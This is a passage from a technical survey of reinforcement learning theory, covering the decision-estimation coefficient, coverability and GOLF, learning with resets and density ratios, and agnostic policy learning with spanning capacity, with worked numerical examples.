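For a class of N_mod models, the total estimation error can be kept to at most ln N_mod in expectation. The learner weights each model in proportion to the probability it assigned to the data so far, and uses the weighted mixture as its estimate m̂. Over T episodes, the mixture assigns the observed data at least 1/N_mod times the probability that the true model does. Its total logarithmic loss therefore exceeds the true model's by at most ln N_mod, and this excess bounds the expected Hellinger error. The upper bound allows mixtures as reference models because m̂ is a mixture and usually not in the class.

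For K arms, the regret is at most KT/γ + γ ln N_mod. The choice γ = √(KT/ln N_mod) balances the two terms and gives

2√(KT ln N_mod).

With ten arms, a million models and a million rounds, the regret bound is about 23,500, or 2.4% of the largest possible total reward. If the learner applies inverse gap weighting separately in each context and estimates only mean rewards, the same argument gives the contextual-bandit rate √(KT ln N), which Exp4 also attains.

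### The lower bound

Suppose some learner runs in the reference environment m₀. Over T episodes its average choice of policy is a distribution p. The DEC is a minimum over p, so for this p there is a model m in which the regret is at least DEC_γ plus γ times the evidence. If the evidence is weak, the learner can't tell m from m₀, behaves almost the same way in both, and suffers that regret in m. To collect strong evidence, it has to give up reward at the rate γ. Foster, Kakade and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on regret, which holds with moderate probability, of order

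max over γ of min(T·DEC_γ, γ).

The DEC in this bound is taken only over models whose best value exceeds that of m₀ by at most about γ/T. For K arms, KT/γ equals γ when γ = √(KT), which gives the known optimal rate √(KT). The 2016 tree is a bandit with K^H arms, so its DEC is of order K^H/γ and the lower bound becomes exponential in H.

The table lists some lower bounds that the DEC recovers, up to logarithmic factors. S is the number of states and d is the number of features.

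| Problem | Lower bound on regret from the DEC | Best possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| K-armed bandit | √(KT) | the same |
| Small MDP | √(HSKT) | the same, up to factors of H |
| Linear bandit | √(dT) | d√T |
| Linear MDP | √(dT) | d√T, up to factors of H |
| Bandit whose reward is a single neuron | exponential in d | the same |
| Linear Q*, no randomness | d | the same, up to factors of H |
| Linear Q*, random environment | exponential in min(d, H) | the same |

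For linear Q*, the DEC doesn't fall like 1/γ. Foster, Kakade and colleagues give a family of MDPs, for any d of at least 512, in which it stays above 1/48 until γ reaches

min(2^H, e^(d/1024)) / 512.

With 50 steps and 36,000 features, this threshold is about 2.2 trillion. While γ is below it, T·DEC_γ is proportional to T, so the learner keeps losing a constant fraction of the reward for exponentially many episodes. This recovers the exponential lower bounds that Weisz and others proved by special constructions. In the deterministic version, the corresponding lower bound of 1/12 on the DEC holds only up to γ = d/48.

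The two bounds together give a test for learnability. If the model class is convex and its estimation complexity grows no faster than T^q for some q < 1, then an algorithm can achieve regret of order T^p for some p < 1 if and only if the DEC falls at least as fast as (1/γ)^r for some r > 0. A later result removed the convexity requirement.

### Low Bellman rank

Earlier sufficient conditions for sample-efficient learning give upper bounds on the DEC. Foster, Kakade and colleagues prove that the DEC of a bilinear class with d-dimensional vectors is at most 4H²L²d/γ if the learner can test hypotheses on ordinary episodes of the policies it runs. Here L is the largest size of the discrepancy function. If every environment in the model class has Q-type Bellman rank at most M, the result applies with d = M and L = 2, so the DEC is at most 16H²M/γ.

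With M = 10, H = 10 and a million models, E2D then has an average regret of at most 0.1 after about 88 million episodes. OLIVE's explicit guarantee at the same M and H, for the V-type rank and K = 4, was about 90 trillion. The V-type rank calls for random actions, which E2D takes with a small probability at each step. The bound on the DEC then falls only like 1/√γ, and the regret is of order

(d ln N_mod)^(1/3) · T^(2/3),

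leaving out H and L.

In the comparison with OLIVE, the million candidates are value functions for OLIVE but complete models of the environment for E2D. In the factory with twenty machines, the models had about 2,000 times the capacity of the value functions, which alone multiplies E2D's regret bound by about 45.

### A constraint in place of a penalty

In the 2021 results, the lower bound used a smaller neighbourhood of models than the upper bound, and it didn't allow mixtures as reference models. Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, removed both discrepancies by changing the definition. Their *constrained* DEC doesn't subtract the evidence. It restricts the opponent to models that produce little of it. In the version for a learner that only has to output a good policy at the end, it is

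cDEC_ρ(m₀) = min over p and q, max over m, of E_p[ V_m* − V_m(π) ],

where m ranges over the models with E_q[ D²(m(π), m₀(π)) ] ≤ ρ². The learner explores with the distribution q and draws its final policy from p, so exploratory policies may be bad ones.

For K arms, let q be uniform and let p always choose the best arm of m₀. A model that satisfies the constraint can differ from m₀ by at most ρ√K in any arm's mean reward, since a larger difference on one arm would violate the constraint. The mean reward of the learner's output arm is therefore within 2ρ√K of the best under that model.

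Foster, Golowich and Han prove that after T episodes, up to logarithmic factors, every learner's final policy loses at least cDEC_ρ at

ρ = √(1/T),

in the worst environment of the class, and that a version of E2D loses at most cDEC_ρ at

ρ = √(ln N_mod/T).

Both statements take the worst case over reference models, including mixtures, so mixtures are inherent to the problem rather than a by-product of how E2D builds its estimates. The constrained version is always at most the penalty version plus γρ², but the two aren't equivalent in general.

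The upper bound for T episodes equals the lower bound for T/ln N_mod episodes, where ln N_mod is the capacity of the model class. The bounds therefore determine the number of episodes a class requires up to a factor of about ln N_mod. The paper calls the role of this factor "a deep issue that necessitates future research".

### Where the truth lies between the bounds

The optimal regret can be near either the lower or the upper bound. Suppose each episode shows one of a million equally likely images and the learner picks one of two actions. For each image, one action gives reward 1 and the other 0, and the class contains all 2^1,000,000 ways of assigning the good actions. Inverse gap weighting can be applied to each image separately, so the DEC is at most 2/γ, however many images there are. The lower bound on regret after 100,000 episodes is then of order √(2 × 100,000), about 450. But at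 least 90% of the images are new when they appear, and the learner can only guess on a new image, so its regret is at least about 45,000. The difficulty is all in estimation rather than exploration, and the DEC lower bound doesn't account for it.

The K-armed bandit with every possible reward distribution is at the other end. Its model class is infinite, so ln N_mod is infinite too, but a learner can still achieve √(KT), which matches the lower bound, because it can find the best arm without learning the shape of each reward distribution. The secret-path family is a milder case. At H = 20, its decision-estimation coefficient is zero at γ = 2, and E2D's regret bound is 2 ln(2^18), or about 25, although one episode is enough.

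Neither bound is tight for every problem. For linear bandits, the optimal rate is d√T. The DEC lower bound gives √(dT), which is too low by a factor of √d, while a version of the upper bound with a smaller estimation term gives the correct rate. For the K-armed bandit, the same version gives √(KT log K), which is too high, and the lower bound is correct. Foster, Kakade and colleagues conclude that a full answer needs another complexity parameter besides the DEC. They add that in every application they know of, the estimation term for the policies contributes less to regret than the DEC and doesn't seem to determine whether a problem is learnable.

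### Estimating less than the whole model

One version of the bound replaces the number of models with the number of policies that are optimal in some model, which can be smaller. The DEC must then allow mixtures of models as the true model. This makes no difference in a K-armed bandit, because a mixture of reward distributions is another reward distribution. But a mixture of MDPs usually isn't an MDP, and the DEC of the mixtures can be exponential in H. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026) explains that mixtures appear because their DEC also governs the adversarial setting, where the environment may change its model every round.

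Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2025), in *Decision Making in Hybrid Environments*, generalise both versions. The learner sorts pairs of a model and a policy into groups and estimates only which group is the right one. With G groups, the regret is at most

γ ln G + T·(exploration cost),

where the exploration cost is at most a DEC that lets the opponent mix the models within each group. If every model has its own group, this is the original bound. If there is one group per policy, it is the economical version. One group per value function lies between the two and reduces the estimation cost to the capacity of F. Fine groups make estimation expensive and coarse groups make exploration expensive.

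Grouping models reduces capacity but can greatly increase the decision-estimation coefficient, as a combination lock shows. Suppose each step after the first has a good and a bad state, which the learner sees as the labels x and y. A model specifies the correct sequence of actions and, for each step, which label marks the good state. With H = 20 and two actions there are 2^39 models, with a capacity of 27. Each is a small MDP with two states per step, so the coefficient is low. Grouping all models that share the correct sequence reduces the capacity to 14. But an opponent that mixes all the labellings in a group makes the labels random, which turns the problem into the hidden lock of 2016, with a coefficient of order 2^20/γ. Grouping by Q* avoids this increase here because Q* differs between labellings, so each model keeps its own group.

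*Decision Making in Hybrid Environments* uses one group per value function and obtains regret of order √T when Q* and V* are both linear, improving on the previous best rate of T^(2/3). The method didn't extend to bilinear classes in general or to classes of low Bellman-eluder dimension.

The *optimistic* DEC, which Foster and others introduced in 2023, is another way to make the regret bound depend on the capacity of F. The learner estimates only value functions, and it explores both by optimism, as OLIVE and GOLF do, and by seeking information. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2025), in *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs*, dropped the optimism. Their coefficient, Dig-DEC, relies on information gain alone. It is never larger than the optimistic DEC and is far smaller in some constructed cases. They also improved the way the learner estimates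 value functions, and the regret rates fell.

| How the learner tests value functions | Optimistic DEC (2023) | Dig-DEC (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors, on the policies it runs | T^(3/4) (31,600) | T^(2/3) (10,000) |
| Average errors, with separate exploratory actions | T^(5/6) (100,000) | T^(7/9) (46,400) |
| Squared errors, Bellman-complete class | T^(2/3) (10,000) | √T (1,000) |

The last entry is the first DEC-based method to match GOLF's dependence on T. It also covers Bellman-complete classes with bounded coverability, a later condition on data distributions.

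In this work, "model-free" means only that the regret bound doesn't depend on the number of models. The learner may know the whole model class and use unlimited computation. This is a weaker meaning than in the lower bound of Sun and colleagues, which restricts the information available to the algorithm.

Dig-DEC also handles environments where the transitions are fixed but an adversary changes the rewards from episode to episode, as long as the rewards are linear in known features. Previously, optimistic methods needed to see the full reward function after each episode, because an optimistic update requires an explicit estimate of it.

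### When the distributions are too rich to estimate

The gap is easiest to study at H = 1. Hanneke and Wang (2024), in *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Stochastic Noisy Bandits*, consider a class F of possible mean-reward functions on a set of arms, finite or infinite, and allow any noise that keeps rewards between 0 and 1. They ask when a learner can find an arm within ε of the best after a bounded number of pulls. Their answer uses one quantity, the *generalized maximin volume*:

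v(ε) = max over p, min over f in F, of the probability that an arm drawn from p is within ε of the best arm of f.

The class is learnable exactly when v(ε) is positive for every ε. If it is, the learner draws about ln(2/δ)/v(ε/2) arms from p, at least one of which is probably good, and tests each of them. For the converse, suppose a learner succeeds with T pulls when rewards are 0 or 1, and its rewards are then replaced with fair coin flips. With probability 2^−T the flips match the rewards the arms would have given, so for every f the learner outputs a good arm with probability at least (1 − δ)·2^−T. The distribution of its output is therefore a p with positive volume, so v(ε) is positive.

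For K arms with no structure, v = 1/K. If only one of infinitely many arms is good, no learner can reliably find it, and v = 0. For linear rewards on a ball in d dimensions, v is at least of order ε^d.

The volume v determines whether a class is learnable, but it only loosely bounds the number of pulls needed. Up to logarithmic factors, that number lies between log(1/v) and 1/v, and Hanneke and Wang show that every value in this range occurs. Their examples arrange the arms in a tree. An arm at a branching point has mean reward 1/3 if the good arm lies to the left and 2/3 if it lies to the right. The last branches lead to buckets of arms, where pulling one arm gives no information about the others. With 2^20 final arms, the learner searches through about 20 branchings if each bucket holds one arm, but must try about a million arms if a single bucket holds them all.

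The constrained DEC can't separate learnable from unlearnable classes when the reward noise is arbitrary. No learner can then estimate the full reward distributions, so the radius ρ in the upper bound never shrinks enough to exclude any function. Hanneke and Wang compare the class of all functions on two arms, which is learnable, with the class of functions that equal ½ on one arm and 0 on infinitely many others, which isn't. At that radius, the constrained DEC is ½ for both.

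Two changes repair it. The constraint compares mean rewards by squared difference, so the learner needs ordinary regression instead of an estimate of whole distributions. The opponent now maximises the probability that the learner's arm is more than ε worse than the best, rather than the expected loss. F is learnable with arbitrary noise exactly when, for every ε, the new coefficient falls below 1 at some T.

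No such characterisation can cover all model classes. Hanneke and Yang showed in 2023 that, with noiseless rewards, the standard axioms of mathematics don't settle whether some classes are learnable. The 2021 learnability theorem avoids this problem because it assumes a bounded estimation cost.

*Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) also changes the kind of estimation used in contextual bandits. E2D needs estimates that are accurate on average over a sequence of episodes that its own choices influence. The Decision-Offline-Estimation Coefficient is designed for *offline* estimates, which come from ordinary regression on a batch of data. It replaces Hellinger distance with a coverage term that measures how well the learner's distribution over actions covers the alternatives it competes with.

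In 2024, Chen and others completely characterised learnability for bandits by adding a separate measure of estimation complexity to the DEC. *Decision Making in Hybrid Environments* reports that this approach still leaves a significant gap in reinforcement learning. In October 2025, Liu and co-authors described the trade-off between estimating models and exploring, and the gap between the bounds, as "largely unsolved".

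## 2022 to 2026: coverability

An offline learner with a Bellman-complete class needs few samples if its data cover the contexts and actions that policies can reach. An online learner starts with no data, but in some environments a distribution with good coverage exists, though the learner doesn't know it. Xie, Foster and colleagues proved in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* that the existence of such a distribution, a condition they called *coverability*, is enough for sample-efficient online learning. Unlike Bellman rank and its successors, coverability doesn't depend on the values that candidate functions predict.

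### Definition and a small example

Let d_π(x, a) be the probability that policy π reaches context x at step h and takes action a there. The coverability coefficient is

C = max over h, min over μ, max over π, x and a, of d_π(x, a) / μ(x, a),

where μ ranges over all distributions on context-action pairs. It is the best coverage ratio that any dataset could have, including one designed with full knowledge of the environment.

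In the two-step environment, going left always leads to u, and going right leads to v with probability 3/4 and to u otherwise. The table covers the second step.

| Pair | Highest probability under any policy | Best data distribution μ |
|---|---|---|
| u, left | 1 | 2/7 |
| u, right | 1 | 2/7 |
| v, left | 3/4 | 3/14 |
| v, right | 3/4 | 3/14 |
| Total | 3.5 | 1 |

In every row, the highest probability divided by μ is 3.5. Xie and colleagues call the total in the middle column *cumulative reachability* and prove that it always equals the best coverage ratio. The proof has two halves.

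- No distribution does better than the total. If μ has a coverage ratio of c, the highest probability of each pair is at most c·μ(x, a). Adding this up over all pairs gives a total of at most c, because μ sums to 1.
- One distribution attains it. Let μ(x, a) be the pair's highest probability divided by the total. Then no policy's probability exceeds μ(x, a) times the total.

At the first step the total is 2, so C = 3.5 over all policies. This value depends only on the environment. C can be smaller over fewer policies, and the theorems of Xie and colleagues use only the greedy policies of F. If F consists of Q* and the two wrong functions f₁ and f₂ from earlier, every greedy policy goes right at the second step. The total there falls to 1.75, so C falls to 2, the total at the first step.

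Cumulative reachability makes C easy to compute in familiar cases. In the 2016 tree, each of the K^H leaves has a policy that reaches it with probability 1, so C = K^H, or about a million for K = 2 and H = 20. In an MDP with S states per step, C is at most SK. The visible combination lock has at most two states per step, so its C is at most 4 when K = 2. In a contextual bandit, the policy doesn't affect which context appears, so C is at most K regardless of the number of images.

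Low coverability isn't necessary for sample-efficient learning. The tree that gives a reward of 1/20 for every correct action takes only 20 episodes to solve, but it has the same C as the original tree because C doesn't depend on rewards. A linear bandit with 50 features and a million actions can have a C of a million. Low coverability also isn't sufficient when the function class has high capacity, as in the contextual bandit whose class contains every possible reward function on images.

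### Why GOLF succeeds

Xie and colleagues didn't need a new algorithm. They reanalysed GOLF, which discards functions whose squared Bellman errors are too large and follows the most optimistic survivor. If F is Bellman-complete, GOLF's regret over T episodes is at most of order

H · √(C · T · log N),

up to logarithmic factors in T, H and 1/δ. This is the earlier bound for GOLF with C in place of the Bellman-eluder dimension. For contextual bandits it gives √(KT log N), which is optimal. GOLF also finds an ε-optimal policy in about H²C log N/ε² episodes, although it never estimates the distribution μ and doesn't need to know C.

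As in the earlier proof for GOLF, the regret is at most the sum of the average Bellman errors of the chosen functions f_t under their own policies, and each f_t has small squared errors on all earlier data. Write e_t(x, a) for the Bellman error of f_t at a pair, d_t(x, a) for the pair's probability in episode t, and D_t(x, a) for the sum of its probabilities in all earlier episodes. Then

Σ D_t(x, a) · e_t(x, a)² ≤ a constant times β,

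where the sum runs over pairs and β is GOLF's tolerance, of order log(THN/δ).

The policy of episode t may visit state-action pairs that earlier policies almost never reached. Xie and colleagues handle this problem by giving every pair a *burn-in phase*, which lasts until D_t(x, a) reaches C·μ(x, a). No single policy visits the pair with probability above C·μ(x, a), so the visits during burn-in add up to at most 2C·μ(x, a). Errors are at most 1 and μ sums to 1, so burn-in contributes at most 2C to the total error per step over all T episodes. Some pairs may be visited too rarely to finish burn-in, but this bound still covers them.

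For the remaining visits, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Σ d_t · e_t ≤ √( Σ d_t² / D_t ) · √( Σ D_t · e_t² ),

where the sums run over episodes and pairs. The second factor is at most of order √(βT). In the first factor, replace one of the two copies of d_t by the pair's highest probability under any policy. What remains for each pair is the sum of d_t/D_t over episodes. If the policies visit the pair equally often, this sum grows like 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which is about log T, and Xie and colleagues prove the same growth for any sequence of policies. Adding up the highest probabilities over all pairs gives at most C, by the equality with cumulative reachability. The regret at each step is therefore at most of order √(C·β·T·log T), and there are H steps.

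This *change of measure* from the earlier policies' data to the current policy requires the error of f_t to be small at the individual state-action pairs the earlier policies visited. A small average error under each earlier policy doesn't guarantee this, because positive and negative errors can cancel.

### Noise that the agent can't control

In an *exogenous block MDP*, the hidden state has a controllable, or *endogenous*, part and an *exogenous* part that evolves by itself. For example, suppose the camera of the robot on the ten-by-ten grid also records traffic through a window. The robot's position is the endogenous part, and the traffic is the exogenous part. Each image determines both parts, but the learner doesn't know the decoder that extracts the position. The reward depends only on the position and the action.

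A policy can make position correlate with traffic, for example by turning left whenever a red car passes. Although there are enormously many such policies, C is at most the number of controllable states times the number of actions, which is 400 for 100 controllable states and four actions.

To see why, fix the whole sequence of traffic in an episode. A policy that reacts to this traffic then behaves like some ordinary policy for moving the robot. Its probability of being at position s and taking action a is therefore no higher than the best that any policy achieves without traffic. Averaging over the sequences that end in traffic state ξ gives

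P(s, ξ, a) ≤ P(ξ) · (highest probability of s and a without traffic).

The probabilities P(ξ) sum to 1, so adding exogenous noise does not increase cumulative reachability. Xie and colleagues prove this for any MDP, and also when the learner sees images that reveal the state instead of the state itself. *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* (2024) shows that rich observations also do not affect a version of coverability that counts states without actions.

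With S controllable states, GOLF's regret is then at most of order H√(SKT log N). Earlier algorithms for exogenous block MDPs required the controllable part to evolve deterministically or heavily restricted how observations arise. GOLF's result allows randomness in both but requires completeness, which is hard to satisfy here. Suppose a candidate function treats a red car as a sign of reward. Its backup predicts how likely a red car is at the next step, given the current traffic. F must also contain this forecast and the forecast's own backup, so building F requires knowledge of how traffic evolves. Xie and colleagues describe the result as a "luckiness" guarantee, which applies whenever F happens to be complete.

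### Errors that cancel

Bellman rank and the Bellman-eluder dimension can be arbitrarily large in exogenous block MDPs. Xie and colleagues prove this with an example that builds on a 2022 construction by Efroni and co-authors. The example has two actions, two steps, a complete class of d functions and a coverability coefficient of at most 6, but its Bellman-eluder dimension is at least d − 1.

The start context shows d fair coin flips, each +1 or −1, which remain visible at the second step. The agent moves to one of three states, "plus", "minus" or "safe". The second-step reward is ½ in plus and minus and ¾ in safe, regardless of the coins and the agent's actions. The function class F contains Q* and one incorrect function f_i for each coin i. The function f_i predicts a reward of 1 in the state that matches coin i, 0 in the opposite state and ¾ in safe, so its greedy policy moves to the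 matching state, where the actual reward is ½.

Suppose we test f_i on data from the policy of another function f_j. That policy always goes to the state that matches coin j. Coins i and j agree half the time, so f_i predicts 1 in half of the episodes and 0 in the other half. Its average prediction is ½, which equals the true reward.

| Policy that collects the data | Average error of f_i | Average squared error of f_i |
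|---|---|---|
| Greedy policy of f_i | ½ | ¼ |
| Greedy policy of f_j | 0 | ¼ |

Among the wrong functions, the matrix of average Bellman errors has ½ on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so its rank is d. The Bellman-eluder dimension is also at least d, because each policy reveals an error that the previous policies did not. Both results hold whether the roll-in policy or the candidate chooses the second action, since that action has no effect.

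Every f_i predicts a starting value of 1 and Q* predicts ¾, so OLIVE tries the wrong functions first. Each elimination removes only the function whose policy it has just run, so with a million coins OLIVE needs at least a million rounds. GOLF measures squared errors. Under any of these policies, every wrong function accumulates a squared error of ¼ per episode, so GOLF discards all of them after about 4β episodes, or 80 if β is 20.

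The class meets GOLF's assumption. The transitions are deterministic and the coins don't change, so each function's first-step predictions are exact backups of its second-step ones, and the last backup is the true reward, which Q* predicts. Coverability is at most 9 because there are three controllable states and three actions. Twenty independent coins are enough for the example, since the argument only requires that any two coins agree half the time, and the products of different nonempty subsets of the 20 coins have this property. These products give 1,048,575 wrong functions from about a million exogenous states.

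### How large an error is, and how often it occurs

A natural fix is to define the Bellman-eluder dimension with squared errors under the earlier policies, but this still can't explain GOLF's regret bound. Xie and colleagues show this with two problems, which we present here with a million episodes.

- In a bandit with 100 arms, every arm pays 1 with probability 0.5, except for one that pays 1 with probability 0.51.
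- In a two-step problem, the agent reaches a context y with probability 0.01 whatever it does. At y, one of 100 actions pays 1. Nothing else pays anything.

In both problems a wrong function has an average error of 0.01 under its own greedy policy, and the repaired dimension is about 100. In the bandit, however, every algorithm must incur regret on the order of T^(2/3) = 10,000 for some choice of the good arm. The two-step problem has a C of at most 2, and GOLF's regret there is of order √T = 1,000, up to logarithmic factors. A wrong function in the two-step problem is off by a full unit whenever y appears, so its average *squared* error is 0.01. In the bandit the average squared error is 0.0001, so evidence against a wrong function builds up a hundred times more slowly.

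The *sequential extrapolation coefficient* (SEC) takes this into account. For a step h and any sequence of functions f_t and policies π_t, add up

( average Bellman error of f_t under π_t )² / max(1, total squared Bellman error of f_t under π_1, …, π_{t−1})

over T episodes. The SEC is the largest sum over all such sequences and all steps. The numerator measures how much the learner loses by trusting f_t, and the denominator measures how much evidence it already has against f_t.

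If a sequence uses each of the 99 wrong functions, with its own policy, for 10,000 episodes in turn, the sum is 99 in the bandit and about 6 in the two-step problem. In the bandit, the evidence never passes 1, so each function adds 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. In the two-step problem, the evidence passes 1 after 100 episodes, so each function adds only about 0.06.

A single use of Cauchy–Schwarz shows that, for complete classes, GOLF's regret is at most of order H√(SEC·T·log N). The SEC is at most of order C·log T and at most of order d·log T, where d is the Bellman-eluder dimension at accuracy 1/√T. It is therefore small when coverability, Q-type Bellman rank or Bellman-eluder dimension is low. Unlike C, the SEC depends on F as well as on the environment.

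The decision-estimation coefficient is also small when coverability is low, as Xie and colleagues note, but its algorithm E2D needs a model class.

### Coverage that helps only offline

Offline learning can work with weaker kinds of coverage, such as *single-policy* coverage, where the data need to cover only the optimal policy. This can't be a useful condition for online learning, because in every environment the distribution that the optimal policy produces covers that policy perfectly.

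Another weaker condition asks the data to expose the Bellman errors of F without covering every pair. Let C′ be the smallest number such that, for some distribution μ, every function in F and every greedy policy,

squared Bellman errors under the policy ≤ C′ · (squared Bellman errors under μ),

with both sides summed over steps. If F is complete, an offline learner with data from this μ needs a number of samples polynomial in C′, H, log N and 1/ε. Xie and colleagues prove that the online analogue fails. For some environments with X states and two actions, and a complete class with log N of at most H log(2X), any learner needs at least on the order of

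min{ X, 2^Ω(H), 2^Ω(C′) }

episodes, where Ω(H) stands for some fixed multiple of H.

The proof uses the binary tree with a single rewarding leaf. Each function in the class assigns 1 to one context-action pair per step and 0 to all the others, and Q* assigns 1 to the pairs on the path to the reward. The distribution μ follows this path. A function with no Bellman error on this path must assign 1 to the rewarding pair, then to the pair before it, and so on back to the start, so it must be Q*. Every other function has an error of 1 somewhere on the path, and its squared errors under any policy add up to at most H, so C′ is at most H.

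For H = 20, C′ is at most 20, while C is about a million. A learner given data from μ can quickly identify Q*, but an online learner can collect such data only after finding the rewarding leaf. The construction relies on the condition summing errors over steps. In 2022, it was an open question whether a version requiring coverage at every step would be enough.

Other variants do work online. *What can online reinforcement learning benefit from general coverage conditions?* identifies one that bounds an average of powers of the coverage ratio instead of its maximum.

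### Realizability without completeness, offline

GOLF needs completeness, and OLIVE, which doesn't, can't exploit low coverability. Xie and colleagues left open whether coverability and realizability alone are enough.

The question has an answer in the offline setting. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) organises offline theory around what the function class can express and what the data cover. The table gives some of the combinations listed in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026).

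| What the data cover | What the class contains | Completeness | Sample-efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All policies | Q* | Assumed | Yes |
| All policies | Action-value functions of policies | Not assumed | No |
| Every single transition | Q* | Not assumed | Yes |
| Part of what policies reach | Action-value functions of policies | Assumed | Yes |
| Part of what policies reach | Q*, in a linear class | Assumed | Yes |
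| Part of what policies reach | Q*, in a general class | Assumed | No |

The second row is the lower bound Foster and co-authors published in 2022. Jia and co-authors added another negative result in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The last row, from 2026, shows that even completeness isn't enough when the data cover only part of what policies can reach.

The third row is a 2021 result by Xie and Jiang, who used a tournament between candidate functions. It requires *pushforward* coverage, a much stronger condition than ordinary coverage, in which μ covers the distribution of next contexts after every single context and action, however rarely policies get there. Suppose 20 coins produce all the signs in the coin example. Each of the 3 × 2^20 second-step contexts is certain to follow some start context and action, so the smallest possible pushforward ratio is about 3.1 million, while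 ordinary coverability is at most 9.

*Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) assumes that every policy's action-value function is linear in known features and that the data consist of whole episodes with good coverage. Such a class needn't be complete, but slightly modifying the environment at states where the choice of action barely matters turns it into a linear MDP, as in the online algorithm that Weisz and co-authors published in 2023.

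### Learning with resets

GOLF needs completeness to remove the variance that can make a wrong function look better than Q* in squared error. A learner can also remove this variance by sampling repeatedly from the same context. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) studies a learner that can return to any context it has already seen and continue from there. This access, called a *local simulator*, is weaker than a generative model, which can start from contexts the learner has never reached. It is realistic when the environment is a program such as a video game. Go-Explore, a system that beat the best online learners at the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, used this access.

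The SimGolf algorithm follows GOLF's cycle, except that it draws n independent next contexts at each context and action it visits and averages the labels. With one draw in the two-step environment, Q* has a squared error of 0.0675, while the wrong function f₁ has a squared error of about 0.059. Averaging over n draws divides the variance by n but doesn't change the real error of f₁ at v, which is about 0.0019. With six or more draws, Q* has the lower expected error, and no other function has to represent the backup of f₁.

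With rewards of up to 1 per step, SimGolf finds an ε-optimal policy from at most on the order of

H⁵ C² log(N/δ) / ε⁴

samples, up to logarithmic factors, assuming only that C is finite and F contains Q*. The bound grows with C² and 1/ε⁴, where GOLF's grows with C and 1/ε², because the variance left after averaging adds up over all the episodes. To keep the total below the tolerance β, n has to grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

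This settles the case of exogenous block MDPs for learners with resets. The learner needs a set of candidate decoders that includes the true one. The functions that depend on the context only through some candidate decoder form a realizable class, so the learner doesn't have to model the traffic. The bound is of order H⁵S³K³/ε⁴ times the logarithm of the number of decoders. As Li notes for block MDPs, some dependence on this logarithm is unavoidable with plain online access, because identifying the decoder is a supervised-learning problem.

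SimGolf, like GOLF and OLIVE, has to search the whole function class. Mhammedi and colleagues also give a more computationally efficient method that assumes pushforward coverability. Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy turn a related quantity into an exploration objective in *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability*.

### Density ratios in place of completeness

A learner without resets can avoid assuming completeness if it has a second function class. *Harnessing Density Ratios for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) assumes that this class contains the ratios between the context-action distributions of different policies. Its algorithm, GLOW, keeps a value function only if its average Bellman error is small under every weighting in the second class. Like OLIVE's test, this avoids the variance problem, and the weighting reveals errors that would otherwise cancel in the average.

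In the coin example, the average error of f_i on data from the policy of f_j is 0. If contexts whose state matches coin i get a weight of 1 and the others get 0, the average becomes ¼, because only the overestimates remain. The error of Q* is zero under any weights. For environments with low coverability, GLOW needs a number of episodes polynomial in C and the capacities of both classes. It also needs a new realizability assumption, since the learner must know enough about the environment to supply a class that contains the true ratios.

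### The open case

Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture, by analogy with the offline lower bounds, that coverability and realizability are not enough for sample-efficient learning without resets or density ratios. The analogy doesn't prove the conjecture, because an online learner, unlike an offline one, can choose policies that tell its remaining candidates apart.

In the essay *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, which cites work from 2025, Li calls this one of the most fundamental problems in the theory and knows of no paper that addresses it directly. More recent guarantees, including Liu and colleagues' Dig-DEC bound and the one in *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026), still assume completeness.

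Li's essay explains why a lower bound would be hard to construct. A learner with a model class succeeds with a number of episodes polynomial in C and log N_mod, so log N_mod would have to be exponential in H while log N stays small. N must still be exponential in H, or the learner could run every greedy policy. For H = 20, this means about a million value functions (log N ≈ 14) shared among roughly 2^(2^20) models (log N_mod ≈ 727,000). The problem would also have to be easy with resets. The known hard examples with rich observations don't meet these requirements because their value class is as large as their model class.

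Low coverability is not enough for sample-efficient learning if the learner has only a class of policies. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) points to environments with constant coverability where such a learner needs a number of episodes exponential in the horizon H. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the learner can't exploit low coverability even with a generative model. This result doesn't contradict SimGolf's guarantee, because the value class for the hard environments has a capacity exponential in H.

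## 2023 to 2026: measures that depend only on the policy class

Bellman rank, coverability and the decision-estimation coefficient all depend on the environment. *Agnostic policy learning* drops value functions, which helps test whether the class alone can determine if sample-efficient learning is possible. The learner receives a class Π of policies and must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is within ε of the best in Π. The environment can be any MDP, and Π need not contain an optimal policy. The capacity of the class is log |Π|.

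A policy class gives the learner less information than a value class, but a good policy can be much simpler than the corresponding value function.

The 2016 lower bound holds for the class of all K^H action sequences, which rules out capacity as the right measure. But some classes of that size are easy to learn. Jia, Li, Rakhlin, Sekhari and Srebro asked in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* whether another number computed from Π alone determines how many episodes a learner needs, as the VC dimension does for classification.

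### Counting what a class can reach

Their candidate is the *spanning capacity*, span(Π). In a deterministic MDP, each policy traces a single path, so the policies in Π together reach some number of distinct context-action pairs at each step h. The spanning capacity is the largest such number over all steps and all deterministic MDPs with the same contexts, actions and horizon. It never exceeds K^H, |Π|, or K times the number of contexts. In a contextual bandit it is at most K.

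The table gives examples with two actions, called 0 and 1, a horizon of 20 and 2^20 contexts per step.

| Policies in the class | ln \|Π\| | Spanning capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Play 1 in one context and 0 everywhere else | 16.9 | 21 |
| Play 1 in at most two contexts and 0 everywhere else | 33.0 | at most 800 |
| Play either action in one fixed context per step, and 0 everywhere else | 13.9 | at most 21 |
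| Play 1 in contexts numbered i or higher, for some threshold i | 13.9 | 1,048,576 |
| Play a fixed sequence of 20 actions, whatever the contexts | 13.9 | 1,048,576 |

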